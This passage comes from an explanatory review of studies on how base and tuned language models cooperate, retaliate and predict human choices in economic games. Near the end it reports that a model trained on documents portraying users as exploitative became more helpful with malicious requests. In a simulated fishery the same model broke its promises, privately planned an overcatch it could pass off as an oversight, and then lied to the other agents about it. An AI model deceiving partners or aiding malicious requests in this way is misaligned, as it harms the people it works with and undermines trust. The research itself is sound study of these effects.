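Shapira and colleagues paired 120 tuned models with base models from the same developers. The pairs came from 23 families and ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. The last three columns show how many comparisons the base models won, then how many the tuned models won.

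| Game | What the person decided | Decisions | All rounds | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split or hold out while the money loses value | 1,788 | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying, over 20 rounds | 3,180 | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
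| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | Which of two options to choose, for ten rounds | 3,900 | 81–13 | – | – |

In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. People in the first three games played against language models, though the screen showed only a name such as "Alice". In the last two, 195 people faced moves taken from GPT-4's play and knew that their opponent might be a machine.

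For each decision, the model received the rules and the history so far, followed by an unfinished answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each valid answer, without having it generate text. If a model gave 60% to "accept", 30% to "reject" and the rest to irrelevant words, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.60/0.90, or 67%. They then correlated each model's predictions with what people had done, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

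Two filters removed unreliable comparisons. One excluded a pair if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid answers, and the other excluded a pair if both correlations were below 0.3. Base models won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons (91%). The filters favoured base models somewhat, but without them base models still won 380 of 480 (79%).

The margins by which base models win vary a great deal. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's choices, and the tuned version had one of −0.03. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes, Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.51 before tuning and 0.34 after. The median gap in those two games was only 0.04 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.11 for those with at least 14 billion, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 in bargaining. So in the prisoner's dilemma, the closest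 of these games to a test of reciprocity, base models probably win often, but by small margins.

The reported statistical significance also overstates the evidence. Shapira and colleagues give a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the overall result arose by chance, but their calculation treats the 235 comparisons as independent, even though one pair of models can account for four of them and the Qwen family accounts for 97. The advantage appears in all 23 families, which is better evidence than the tiny probability.

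### Controls for the format of the prompt

Base models win even when both models receive the same prompt format, though format may explain part of their lead. Developers train tuned models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn, and base models on ordinary text. In the main comparison, each model received its usual format, and base models won nearly ten comparisons for each one they lost. The ratio was 5.0 to one when both received ordinary text, and 5.3 to one when both received the chat template, which was new to the base models.

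The researchers also varied the prompt wording in bargaining and negotiation. Ten versions produced usable data, including ones that told the model to be selfish, to value fairness or to answer from gut feeling. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. In the version that asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, they won 105 to 3. That result counts against the idea that tuned models have learned how people behave but don't show it because they avoid behaving badly. A model can describe someone else's bad behaviour without behaving badly itself. Still, the models had to answer immediately, and a tuned model might predict better if it could reason first.

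### Why retaliation is an inference

Tuned models did better than base models when there was little or no history. They won more first-round comparisons in all three games where the researchers could test this, though only the lead in bargaining is too large to be explained by chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, tuned models won 20 of 32 usable comparisons over the first three rounds, but base models won 93 of 116 over the next four. Tuned models also won 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between two gambles, which involve no other player.

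Shapira and colleagues also tested 2,416 two-player games that people had played only once, using about 93,000 human choices. Tuned models beat their base versions in 57 of 71 comparisons, but this result is hard to interpret. The paper's list of individual models puts every correlation for these games between −0.13 and 0.16, so the 0.3 filter should have excluded all of them. The list may be wrong. If it is right, both the tuned and base models' predictions were nearly useless.

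The researchers explain the whole pattern with the earlier argument that preference training suppresses behaviour raters would not endorse, including retaliation and other reactions to past rounds. This hypothesis is reasonable and fits the results, but the study never measures retaliation directly. It doesn't sort decisions by what the opponent had just done, so it can't show that tuned models go wrong specifically after an unkind act.

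Many of the decisions are not retaliation. Someone who rejects a split in the bargaining game may want a better one in the next round. A buyer who stops trusting a dishonest seller may be angry or may only be protecting her money. Base models won 29 of 31 comparisons when the seller knew the product's quality, and could therefore lie about it, but only 32 of 46 when the seller did not know. This difference is consistent with base models having learned how people respond to deceit, but it doesn't show whether those people wanted to punish the seller.

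A simpler explanation is that base models are better at continuing patterns. From the second round on, the record includes the person's own earlier choices. If a stubborn bargainer has rejected three offers, a model can predict her next choice well from those rejections, without modelling her reasons. Base models have no advantage in the first round, when there is no pattern to continue.

The paper also uses "normative", its word for the effect of tuning, in two senses. Its explanation treats normative behaviour as what raters would approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, but part of its evidence treats it as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Tuned models' predictions for the single-round games had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. But the only equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's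 dilemma is mutual defection, which few raters would approve of, so a shift towards equilibrium could make an assistant less kind.

### Human behaviour outside games

If base models predict people better mainly because tuning suppresses retaliation, their advantage should be largest where people can retaliate. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured the probability models assigned to each response. Base models predicted people better than their tuned versions did almost everywhere in the collection.

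Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The gap was widest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which includes tasks such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Such word judgements don't involve reciprocity, so much of tuning's effect on predictions of human behaviour is unrelated to reciprocity.

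The average effects Binz and colleagues found were small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images. A value of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. In Qwen models tuned to follow instructions, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Overconfidence alone would not explain the tuned models' worse scores, because they also picked people's actual responses less often.

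Training models to process images made their predictions of people slightly worse, even though this training has little to do with human approval. The effect of further training depends on what developers train a model to do. Centaur, which was trained on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, predicted people better, even in experiments that were new to it, with an effect of 0.28.

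The finding that tuned models are better at predicting single choices between gambles comes from a different kind of task, so it need not contradict this result. A Psych-201 transcript covers a participant's whole session, so the model's input usually includes many of that person's earlier responses, even when each decision is independent of the others. In the gambles study, the model was given one pair of gambles and predicted what share of people chose each. Base models seem to do best when they have a particular person's record to continue, which supports the more mundane explanation.

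Seven of the studies new to Psych-201 involve economic games, including a public goods experiment about punishment. Binz and colleagues report that tuning made models match people less closely in every domain, but they don't report results for each of these experiments. At least two of the seven use the same human data as Shapira and colleagues, so those offer little independent confirmation. Comparing how well base and tuned models predict people's decisions to punish free-riders would be much more informative about negative reciprocity than the average across games.

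### How play changes from stage to stage

The best evidence on how models play games grew out of a study of memory, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had copies of seven tuned models play four games with each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models were shown. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models were shown more rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it was shown two past rounds and 21% when it was shown eighty. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

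*Coopshift*, by some of the same researchers, examines when in training this "memory curse" appears. It tests seven model families as base models, after SFT, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, with 84 combinations of payoffs and five runs of each. The prompt before each choice included a stated 99% chance of another round, an instruction to maximise long-run points, and a history of up to the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The model wrote a short rationale before choosing.

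Six of the games offer two actions, one of which counts as cooperative. They are a public goods game, a three-player trust game, and four games in which players choose whether to share a limited resource, pay to give money to others, volunteer for a costly task that benefits everyone, or join a project that succeeds only if enough players join. The table shows how cooperation in these six games changed, in percentage points, when models could see 40 past rounds instead of 2.

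| Family | Training after SFT | Base model | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | DPO | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | DPO | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Mistral/Zephyr 7B | DPO | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Llama/Tülu 3 8B | DPO | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| InternLM2 7B | RLHF | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | RLHF | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO, another reinforcement method | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
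| Average | | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

A longer record reduced cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after further training. In every family except InternLM2, cooperation fell more at both tuned stages than in the base model.

### SFT or human feedback

SFT added 6.9 points to the decline, about 70% of the total added, before the model had learned from any comparisons between replies. Preference training added another 2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. This counts against attributing the added decline to preference training.

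Both figures are uncertain, however, because they come from only seven families. The averages and spreads that *Coopshift* reports imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points for the decline added by SFT. For the later stage, the interval runs from a further decline of 6.9 points to a recovery of 1.2. The effect of SFT is therefore only just statistically significant, and preference training could have an effect just as large. In Tülu 3 and Nemotron-Cascade, the later stage roughly doubled the decline, while in OLMo 3 it removed about a third of it. DeepSeekMath provides little evidence about human feedback because it is a mathematics model whose last stage did not use human preferences.

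Nemotron-Cascade's developers released more intermediate checkpoints than the main comparison uses. *Coopshift* tests all of them with slightly different payoffs. The figures are average cooperation rates in the same six games.

| Stage | One decision, no history | 2 past rounds visible | 40 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3-8B) | 58% | 61% | 54% |
| SFT | 39% | 56% | 46% |
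| RLHF | 51% | 59% | 39% |
| Training to follow instructions | 66% | 68% | 56% |
| Mathematics | 63% | 69% | 57% |
| Programming | 60% | 63% | 56% |
| Software repair | 60% | 65% | 54% |

RLHF raised cooperation in single decisions by 12 points and lowered it by 7 when the model could see a long history. The next stage, which rewards following explicit instructions about replies, raised cooperation under all three conditions. When they could see 40 rounds, the finished model and the base model cooperated equally, so comparing only those two could miss the large effect of RLHF that later training reversed. Results from one model family can't establish a general rule, but this is the most direct evidence so far that a training stage using human preferences changes how a model plays.

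The seven families show a weaker version of the same split. In the public goods game, the stage after SFT raised average cooperation by 8.6 points in single decisions but lowered it by 0.8 in repeated play with 40 rounds visible. In the volunteering game, it raised cooperation by 2.7 points in single decisions and lowered it by 7.3 in repeated play, and the effect was lower in repeated play for all seven families. In the game about sharing a limited resource, a gain of 3.5 points in single decisions became a loss of 7.1 in repeated play. The difference between single and repeated play was smaller in the games about giving money and joining a project, and it was reversed in the trust game. If raters approve of cooperation, training on their preferences could make a model cooperate when it faces a single question, but that tendency may not persist when a partner defects.

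Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also reflects human preferences in a looser sense, because people choose or write the examples. Developers often use replies from other tuned models as examples too, and those models may have had preference training. The evidence counts against the narrow claim that training on comparisons between replies is the main cause, but it doesn't settle whether training on examples that reflect people's idea of a good assistant has the same effect.

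### Falling cooperation and retaliation

A fall in cooperation is not necessarily a rise in retaliation. Suppose that two copies of a model play each other, and that each cooperates with probability a after its partner has cooperated and b after its partner has defected. In the long run, their cooperation rate p satisfies

p = a × p + b × (1 − p), so p = b / (1 − a + b)

The average cooperation rate alone can't show whether training has made a model's reciprocity stronger or weaker. Suppose two copies of a model play a repeated game, and each cooperates 95% of the time after the other cooperates and 30% of the time after the other defects. Over many rounds, they cooperate 86% of the time. If training makes the model less forgiving, so that the 30% drops to 10%, cooperation falls to 67%. Cooperation also falls to 67% if training instead makes the model worse at returning cooperation, so that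 the 95% drops to 85%. The difference between the two rates, which is the usual measure of reciprocity, rises from 65 points to 85 in the first case and falls to 55 in the second.

*The Memory Curse* offers conflicting clues about which is happening. The paper describes cycles in which one defection triggers retaliation, which stays visible in the record and provokes more. But its abstract links the fall in cooperation to the models writing less about the future in their reasoning, not to "rising paranoia". Terms about the long run made up 50% of the words counted in the combinations that kept cooperating and 34% in the others. The remaining words expressed caution or a focus on the past. However, a chart in the paper shows a "paranoia ratio" rising as the visible history grows.

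In a more useful test, Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, and cooperation largely recovered. The content of the record matters, then, not just its length. But the result does not show whether the model retaliates or copies whatever it sees, because either kind of model would cooperate more after reading a record full of cooperation.

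The same problem affects an experiment that trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the future. Cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose by 15 to 79 points, even in games the examples did not cover. However, 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate more than it learned to think ahead.

*Coopshift* comes closer to measuring retaliation. In a public goods game, it gave tuned models saved records from earlier games and told them that the current round was the last. Models contributed 16 points less after SFT, and 12 points less after further training, when they saw the record than when it was hidden. Contributing less in a final round can't influence later play, so this isn't strategy. It could be resentment, but the records came from tuned models that often withheld their contributions, so the models could also be copying what they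 saw. The 12-point average means little because the effect varied so much between model families, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

Another part of the study used scripted records, including one in which everyone had cooperated and one in which no one had. The published results average over these scripts and report only the effect of saying that the game would continue. Separate results for each script would be a good test of whether tuning changes how a model responds to kind and unkind partners, because models at all three stages saw the same scripts. The effect of saying that the game would continue was small in all but two games. In the public goods game, for example, models across all stages contributed 74% of the time in a final round and 73% when another was almost certain. With the shared resource, the prospect of another round raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14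 after SFT and 25 after further training. In the traveler's dilemma, two players do better together if both claim a large sum, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other. The prospect of another round lowered claims in this game by 8, 11 and 18 points at the same three stages. Tuning seems to have made models more sensitive to the future in both games, but this made cooperation look more instrumental only with the shared resource.

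### What the base models were doing

All of these comparisons treat the base model as a meaningful starting point, which is doubtful when the models play games. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can pay to give money to two others. With 40 rounds visible, base models cooperated 54% of the time on average, compared with 14% after SFT and 10% after further training. The results for individual model families do not support reading this drop as a collapse of generosity.

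| Family | Base model | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama/Tülu 3 | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 1% | 4% | 3% |

Three base models almost always gave, two gave roughly half the time and two almost never did. The first five also hardly changed their behaviour in the public goods game when the payoffs were different. SmolLM2's base model cooperated nearly 100% of the time in five games but claimed close to the minimum in the traveler's dilemma. A model could produce both results by defaulting to certain answers regardless of the game's rules.

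This weakens the claim that tuning amplifies the memory curse. A model that cooperates 100% of the time whatever it reads can't show much response to history. In those families, tuning may have taught the model to respond to the prompt at all, and the prompt's content then led it to cooperate less, which is different from learning to hold grudges. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models did respond to payoffs, at least in some games, and tuning still increased the effect of a longer history in both. These two families provide the best support for the claim.

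Measuring in percentage points may also understate the importance of the later training stage, because cooperation was already low after SFT. In four of the families, further training roughly halved the remaining cooperation, which is a substantial change but a drop of only 5 to 12 percentage points. SFT comes first and has more room to reduce cooperation, so this measure favours the conclusion that SFT matters most.

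Single words can also make a model look generous. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, examined the tuned Llama 3 8B as it chose between "Cooperate" and "Defect". They converted the activity after each of its 32 layers into a provisional answer. These answers favoured defecting for about three quarters of the model's depth, then the probability of cooperating rose to 95% near the end and fell to 39% in the final layer. The effect disappeared when they replaced the two words with neutral labels. Comparisons of base and tuned models whose prompts use the word "cooperate" could therefore pick up a response to the word itself, rather than to generosity or payoffs.

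Prediction studies avoid part of this problem because the base model only has to continue a record of human behaviour. But these studies also need careful prompting. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the unfinished answer with plainer endings such as "Answer:", the probability base models gave to valid choices fell from about 90% to below 10%.

The pairs are not perfectly controlled experiments either, because tuning changes a model's format, ability to follow instructions, confidence and knowledge of mathematics or programming, often all at once. Most pairs in the prediction study combine SFT and preference training in a single step. The models in *Coopshift* have at most 8 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the leading companies' current assistants because the base versions are not public. The prediction gap grows with model size and in newer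 generations of Qwen, so it may well be present in larger systems, but there is no similar evidence about how models play the games themselves.

### Whether the studies conflict

The measurements are compatible, because a tuned model can be worse at predicting people's behaviour in long games and also cooperate less when it plays them. Both sets of studies find that behaviour in a single decision poorly predicts behaviour over many rounds.

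In *Coopshift*, tuned models cooperate less than base models in long games, the opposite of what we would expect if tuning had mainly taught them the fair and cooperative conduct that raters approve of. Tuned models also respond more strongly when cooperating means giving up more points. Two possible explanations don't require a model to have learned anything about kindness or revenge. Tuned models may be following instructions closely, since the prompts told them to maximise their own points. The results may also reflect the shift towards equilibrium play that Shapira and colleagues found in predictions.

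Of the three predictions made earlier, the one that tuned models cooperate unconditionally has the least support, because their cooperation declines as the record grows longer. The other two, that only positive reciprocity survives tuning and that tuning hides reciprocity without removing it, remain open because no study has yet reported how the same model treats a kind and an unkind partner before SFT, after SFT and after preference training.

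## Whether the behaviour depends on wording, beliefs or the partner's intentions

Two of the four tests of internalisation check whether a model's reciprocity depends on the partner's intentions and whether it carries over to new wordings and settings. Few studies apply either test, and those that do use only tuned models.

### One game under two sets of instructions

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the sequential prisoner's dilemma 50 times with each of six sets of payoffs. In one short reply per game, the model gave its choices as the first player, as the second player if the first cooperated, and as the second player if the first defected. Each game was a separate conversation, so its choices could not affect cooperation in later games. The options had names such as LEFT and WEST, so the model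 could not simply have been responding to the word "cooperate".

The researchers compared two system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before the question. One reproduced the instructions given to people in a laboratory experiment, including the advice to raise a hand if they had questions. The other was a shorter version rewritten for a language model. The table shows how often the second player cooperated.

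| Player | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, laboratory instructions | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten and told to be purely self-interested | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten and told to consider what would happen if the other player acted the same way | 99% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o cooperated unconditionally when given the laboratory instructions but looked like an almost perfect reciprocator when given the rewritten ones. Lu and colleagues describe their results as robust to this change, but that is true only of how GPT-4o treats a cooperator, not of how it treats a defector.

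The two prompts differ in many ways, so the cause of the reversal is hard to identify. The rewritten prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, but a player who followed it would also defect after a partner cooperated. When the researchers replaced this instruction with a stronger appeal to self-interest, GPT-4o cooperated with defectors more often.

The answer format may have contributed too. The model had to answer in ones and zeros, and 1 always meant cooperation, so some of the cooperation under the laboratory instructions could come from a tendency to answer 1. The question also included two sample answers, and the first began with 1, 1, 0, which is the reciprocator's strategy of opening with cooperation, returning cooperation and defecting after a defection. The sample can't explain the reversal by itself, because only the system prompt changed between the two versions, but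 GPT-4o may have copied it more readily after the shorter instructions.

The number of points lost by cooperating also had little effect on GPT-4o's choices. In one set of payoffs, a second player who returned cooperation got 45 points instead of 90. People returned cooperation 15% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 90% of the time with the rewritten instructions. o3-mini almost never cooperated in either role, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning models give less.

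### How the role changes generosity

Wording has a similar effect on plain generosity. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, tested open-weight models in the dictator game, with prompts that cast them as either the dictator or the dictator's adviser. Mistral Small 3.2 proposed giving away about 6% of the money as the adviser and about 51% as the dictator. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1% to 45%. Other models hardly changed. OLMo 2 gave roughly half in every version, and Gemma 3 gave nothing.

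Hiding the social nature of the task, for instance by presenting it as a currency exchange, also moved models towards self-interest. Giving them personas had less effect. The size of the sum made almost no difference, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign of consistent preferences. But the preferences are consistent only within one framing, since they moved from almost nothing to an even split when an adviser became a player.

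Some of the models' explanations suggest that they were recalling a different game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept such offers, although a dictator in this experiment kept the whole sum if the other player refused. The recipient in a dictator game has done nothing to repay, so none of these shifts is a change in reciprocity. They still matter for measuring reciprocity, because an experimenter who changes the wording along with the partner's conduct could easily mistake the effect of the wording for reciprocity.

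### A reciprocal pattern without reciprocity

Even GPT-4o's near-perfect score with the rewritten instructions can be explained without any regard for the partner's kindness. Lu and colleagues fitted its choices to a version of the fairness model described earlier, in which α measures how much players dislike being behind and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. They estimated α at 0.035 and β at 0.61 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people.

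In one set of payoffs, mutual cooperation pays 45 each, mutual defection pays 15 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. Leaving aside a small third term in the fitted model, GPT-4o's estimated utility from defecting against a cooperator is 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, which is less than the 45 from cooperating. Its utility from cooperating with a defector is 10 − 0.035 × 80, or about 7, which is less than the 15 from defecting. A player who only dislikes being ahead therefore returns cooperation and defects after defection. With the human estimates, the utility of defecting against a cooperator is about 71, so the average person would defect.

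The same researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to build explicit preferences into GPT-4o, and showed, without meaning to, that a moral rule can produce the pattern too. They made two versions, each from 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Every example listed the payoffs, assumed that other players cooperate about as often as people do, and reasoned step by step to the best choice. For the self-interested version, the best choice was the one with the highest expected payoff. For the moral version, it was the one that maximised

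U = (1 − κ) × A + κ × B

where A is the player's expected payoff against a typical person, B is the payoff the player could expect if the other player followed the same strategy, and κ is the weight on the second consideration, here one half. The term B is a mathematical version of Kant's question about what would happen if everyone acted this way.

After fine-tuning, the self-interested version never cooperated as the second player. The moral version cooperated 89% of the time when the first player had cooperated and 6% when the first player had defected. This again resembles reciprocity, but the formula has no term for how kind the partner has been.

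Suppose each player earns 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 90 and the cooperator 10. After the partner cooperates, defecting would earn 15 more points, but two players who both exploited cooperators would average 50 instead of 75, so cooperation scores higher under the formula. After the partner defects, B has no effect because two players who both open by cooperating never reach that situation. That leaves only self-interest, which favours defecting because it earns 30 points instead of 10.

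The rule and reciprocity lead to different choices when mutual cooperation yields only 45. Two players who exploit cooperators then average 50, more than they would get by cooperating, so the formula favours defecting against a cooperator. With those payoffs, the moral version cooperated 32% of the time after cooperation and 38% after defection. A variant without identity cues defected after every cooperation and cooperated after every defection, the exact opposite of reciprocity. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's cooperation rates were 90% after cooperation and 2% after defection. The training therefore changed the basis of the model's choices, but the change would have been hard to detect with most of the other payoffs.

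The new preferences carried over only partly to other games. In the ultimatum game, the self-interested version rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with 10. In the trust game, it returned money 55% of the time, which a selfish receiver would never do. That figure is less reliable because the published prompt is inconsistent about which first move gives the receiver a choice. Some of the difference between the self-interested and moral versions also appeared outside games. When asked about buying a driverless car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians, the self-interested version rated its willingness at 20% with a relative on board and 87.5% with a coworker. The moral version's ratings were about the same in both cases.

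Lu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives more coherent behaviour than prompting. Their results support this for the game in the training examples, but the fine-tuned preference did not carry over to another game.

### Training a model to expect exploitation

A person who has been cheated often becomes wary of strangers. *Social Priors* tests whether a model's beliefs about people similarly affect its trust, and whether any such effect is specific to its responses to people.

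The researchers started from 1,625 scenarios based on public reports of how people use AI, such as an academic using an assistant to survey a field. Another model wrote four matched sets of documents about these scenarios, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The sets differ in the motive they attribute to most users. In the first, users want to help others, so the academic makes findings accessible to the public. In the second, they want to exploit others, so the academic leaves out contrary evidence and misleads funders. In the third, they pursue legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth, they simply want to finish the task. Each set has 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words.

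The researchers trained three separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set. Each copy then played the sender in a trust game, where it could send up to $10 and the amount sent was tripled. Some prompts included a record of the other player's exchanges with earlier participants, in which that player had returned either generous or very small amounts.

When there was no record, the copies trained on helpful users sent more to a stranger than those trained on exploitative users. But the copies trained on exploitative users still sent $3.47, more than twice the original model's $1.54. Their score on a five-point questionnaire about trust in people had fallen from 4.0 to 1.7, so training on the documents seems to have raised transfers for reasons unrelated to trust. The safest comparisons are therefore between copies that went through the same kind of training, or between conditions for a single copy.

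### The same record from a person and from a random device

The researchers replaced the person's decision with a random device to separate distrust of people from reluctance to part with money. The record showed the same amounts, and the other participant still received whatever the device did not return. This is close to the intention test described at the start. The table gives the average amount sent after a record of ten exchanges. The last two rows come from control experiments.

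| Training documents | Person, generous record | Person, exploitative record | Device, generous record | Device, exploitative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | $6.21 | $3.93 | $5.13 | $3.64 |
| Helpful users | about $8.60 | $4.30 | $8.90 | $5.40 |
| Exploitative users | $7.26 | $0.08 | $8.98 | $7.19 |
| Exploitative users, with descriptions of assistants' behaviour suppressed | $7.95 | $2.09 | $9.73 | $9.35 |
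| Misbehaving AI systems | $7.79 | $0.71 | $7.27 | $1.19 |

After an exploitative record, the copies trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person and most of their money to a device. General stinginess can't explain this difference, since a stingy sender would have kept the money in both cases. Nor can training on just any kind of bad behaviour, since the copies trained on text about misbehaving AI sent little to either the person or the device.

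The original model's figures are more relevant to whether ordinary tuned models respond to intentions. It transferred $2.28 less after an exploitative record than after a generous one when a person decided the return, and $1.49 less when a device did. Most of its response to a bad record therefore remained when no person was responsible for the return. The copies trained on helpful users showed reductions of about $4.30 and $3.50. Only the copies trained to think of people as exploitative distinguished sharply between the person and the device, with reductions of $7.18 and $1.79.

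Even that distinction may not be a response to ill will. A sender who cared only about money could also treat a person and a random device differently, because a run of poor returns from the device may be bad luck, while the same run from a person suggests more to come. The copies' forecasts do not show which explanation is right, because forecasts and choices did not always change together. When the partner was an AI user with a generous record, the copies trained on helpful users and those trained on exploitative users expected almost the same return on $10 ($15.2 and $14.9) but sent about $8.6 and $3.7 respectively.

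Copies trained on helpful users also sent more money after more exploitation. After three exploitative exchanges, copies trained on either kind of user sent a person nothing, but after ten, those trained on helpful users sent $4.30. More evidence of exploitation should not make a sender more trusting, so these models were not simply learning from the record.

The researchers repeated the work with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The copies trained on exploitative users again sent more to a device ($3.50) than to a person with the same bad record ($1.50), but the gap was much smaller than in Qwen. They also sent less to the device than the copies trained on helpful users did ($3.50 against $6.50), whereas in Qwen they had sent more. Training on exploitative users therefore seems to have reduced OLMo's transfers in general as well as its trust in people.

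All of these models were senders, and the partner's record showed how the partner had treated other people. Refusing to send money to someone with a history of keeping it is prudent, and the sender loses nothing if that person would have kept it again. The design shows that beliefs about people can change how a model responds to a person's past conduct. A test of reciprocity would make the model the receiver and compare its response to a sender who chose to trust it with its response to a device that transferred the same amount.

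Outside the game, the Qwen copies trained on exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests and were slightly less helpful with them than the original model. Despite this distrust, they were more helpful than the original with malicious requests, especially when the user's earlier requests had also been exploitative. They also scored far higher on measures of manipulativeness and callousness, so training had changed their character as well as their beliefs.

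In a simulated fishery, one of these copies shared a lake with four unmodified agents in each of 15 groups, and no group sustained the fish stock for a year. The copy usually broke its promises. In one run it privately planned a catch small enough to pass as an oversight, then told the others that it had not meant to overfish. A partner who punishes only deliberate harm is vulnerable to such excuses, though the study does not test whether they delayed retaliation.

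Such beliefs might come from ordinary text about people, without any preference training. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text, the Qwen copies endorsed the exploitative view in 64% of their answers, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. But these copies started from a tuned model, so the result shows only that a small amount of text can shift these beliefs late in training.

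### Changing generosity from inside the model

Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the generous direction described earlier. Steering directly changes a model's internal activity while it generates an answer, rather than changing its prompts or training documents.

To find that direction, they used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which broke the activity in each of the model's 32 layers into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers selected 2,048 features that differed in the same way across nine pairs of generous and selfish prompts, and narrowed these to 655 according to the kinds of task that activated them. Adding up the differences in those features gave one direction for each layer. They then gave the model a neutral prompt and changed its activity to

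h′ = h + αf

where h is the layer's normal activity, f is that layer's direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

As the sender in the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. Because the prompt stayed the same, this is causal evidence that the direction influences the choice. Cook and colleagues report that control vectors, a similar method, also shifted models towards keeping more for themselves.

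The result shows that steering can change a model's generosity or trust, but not that it can change reciprocity. The direction comes from a game in which nobody has treated the model well or badly, and in the trust game the researchers steered only the sender, who moves first. Steering that makes a model more generous could increase what it gives to kind and unkind partners alike.

The direction may not capture trust either. Without steering, Llama gave away 46.4% of its money in the dictator game but invested only 16.4% in the trust game, where the other player could have sent some back. People in Cox's experiments invested more than they gave away. Llama may treat the two games as different kinds of problem, as GPT-4 seemed to.

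*Social Priors* found that steering Qwen along a direction associated with negative emotions changed transfers by at most $0.13, even when the steering was up to about four times the natural difference between the copies trained on helpful and exploitative users. Directions associated with character traits and roles had similarly little effect at moderate strength. These results weaken the idea that something like resentment drives the difference in trust, an idea suggested by the link between negative feelings and punishment in other models.

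An experimenter could test for reciprocity by extracting a direction from the model's activations on pairs of prompts. In one prompt a sender chooses to pass the model $10, and in the other a coin toss forces the transfer. If the direction represents reciprocity, steering the model along it should raise what the model returns to someone who chose to trust it without raising its gifts in the dictator game. Steering along a similar direction for deliberate harm should make the model punish people more when they meant to cause a loss, but not when they caused it by accident. Running both tests on a base model and its later checkpoints would help show whether training removes the model's sensitivity to a partner's intentions or only stops that sensitivity from affecting the assistant's choices.

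## How assistants treat polite and rude users

In ordinary use, an assistant has no points or money to give a user, but it can put in more or less work, and it can carry on or stop. If models have internalised reciprocity, some of this should depend on whether the user is pleasant or unpleasant, even when the task, such as fixing a broken spreadsheet, stays the same.

Polite words are a weak form of kindness because typing "please" carries no risk, unlike sending someone $10 in a trust game. Abuse is a clearer example of unkindness, and it is the subject of the most detailed study of ordinary use.

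### Repeated abuse during a harmless task

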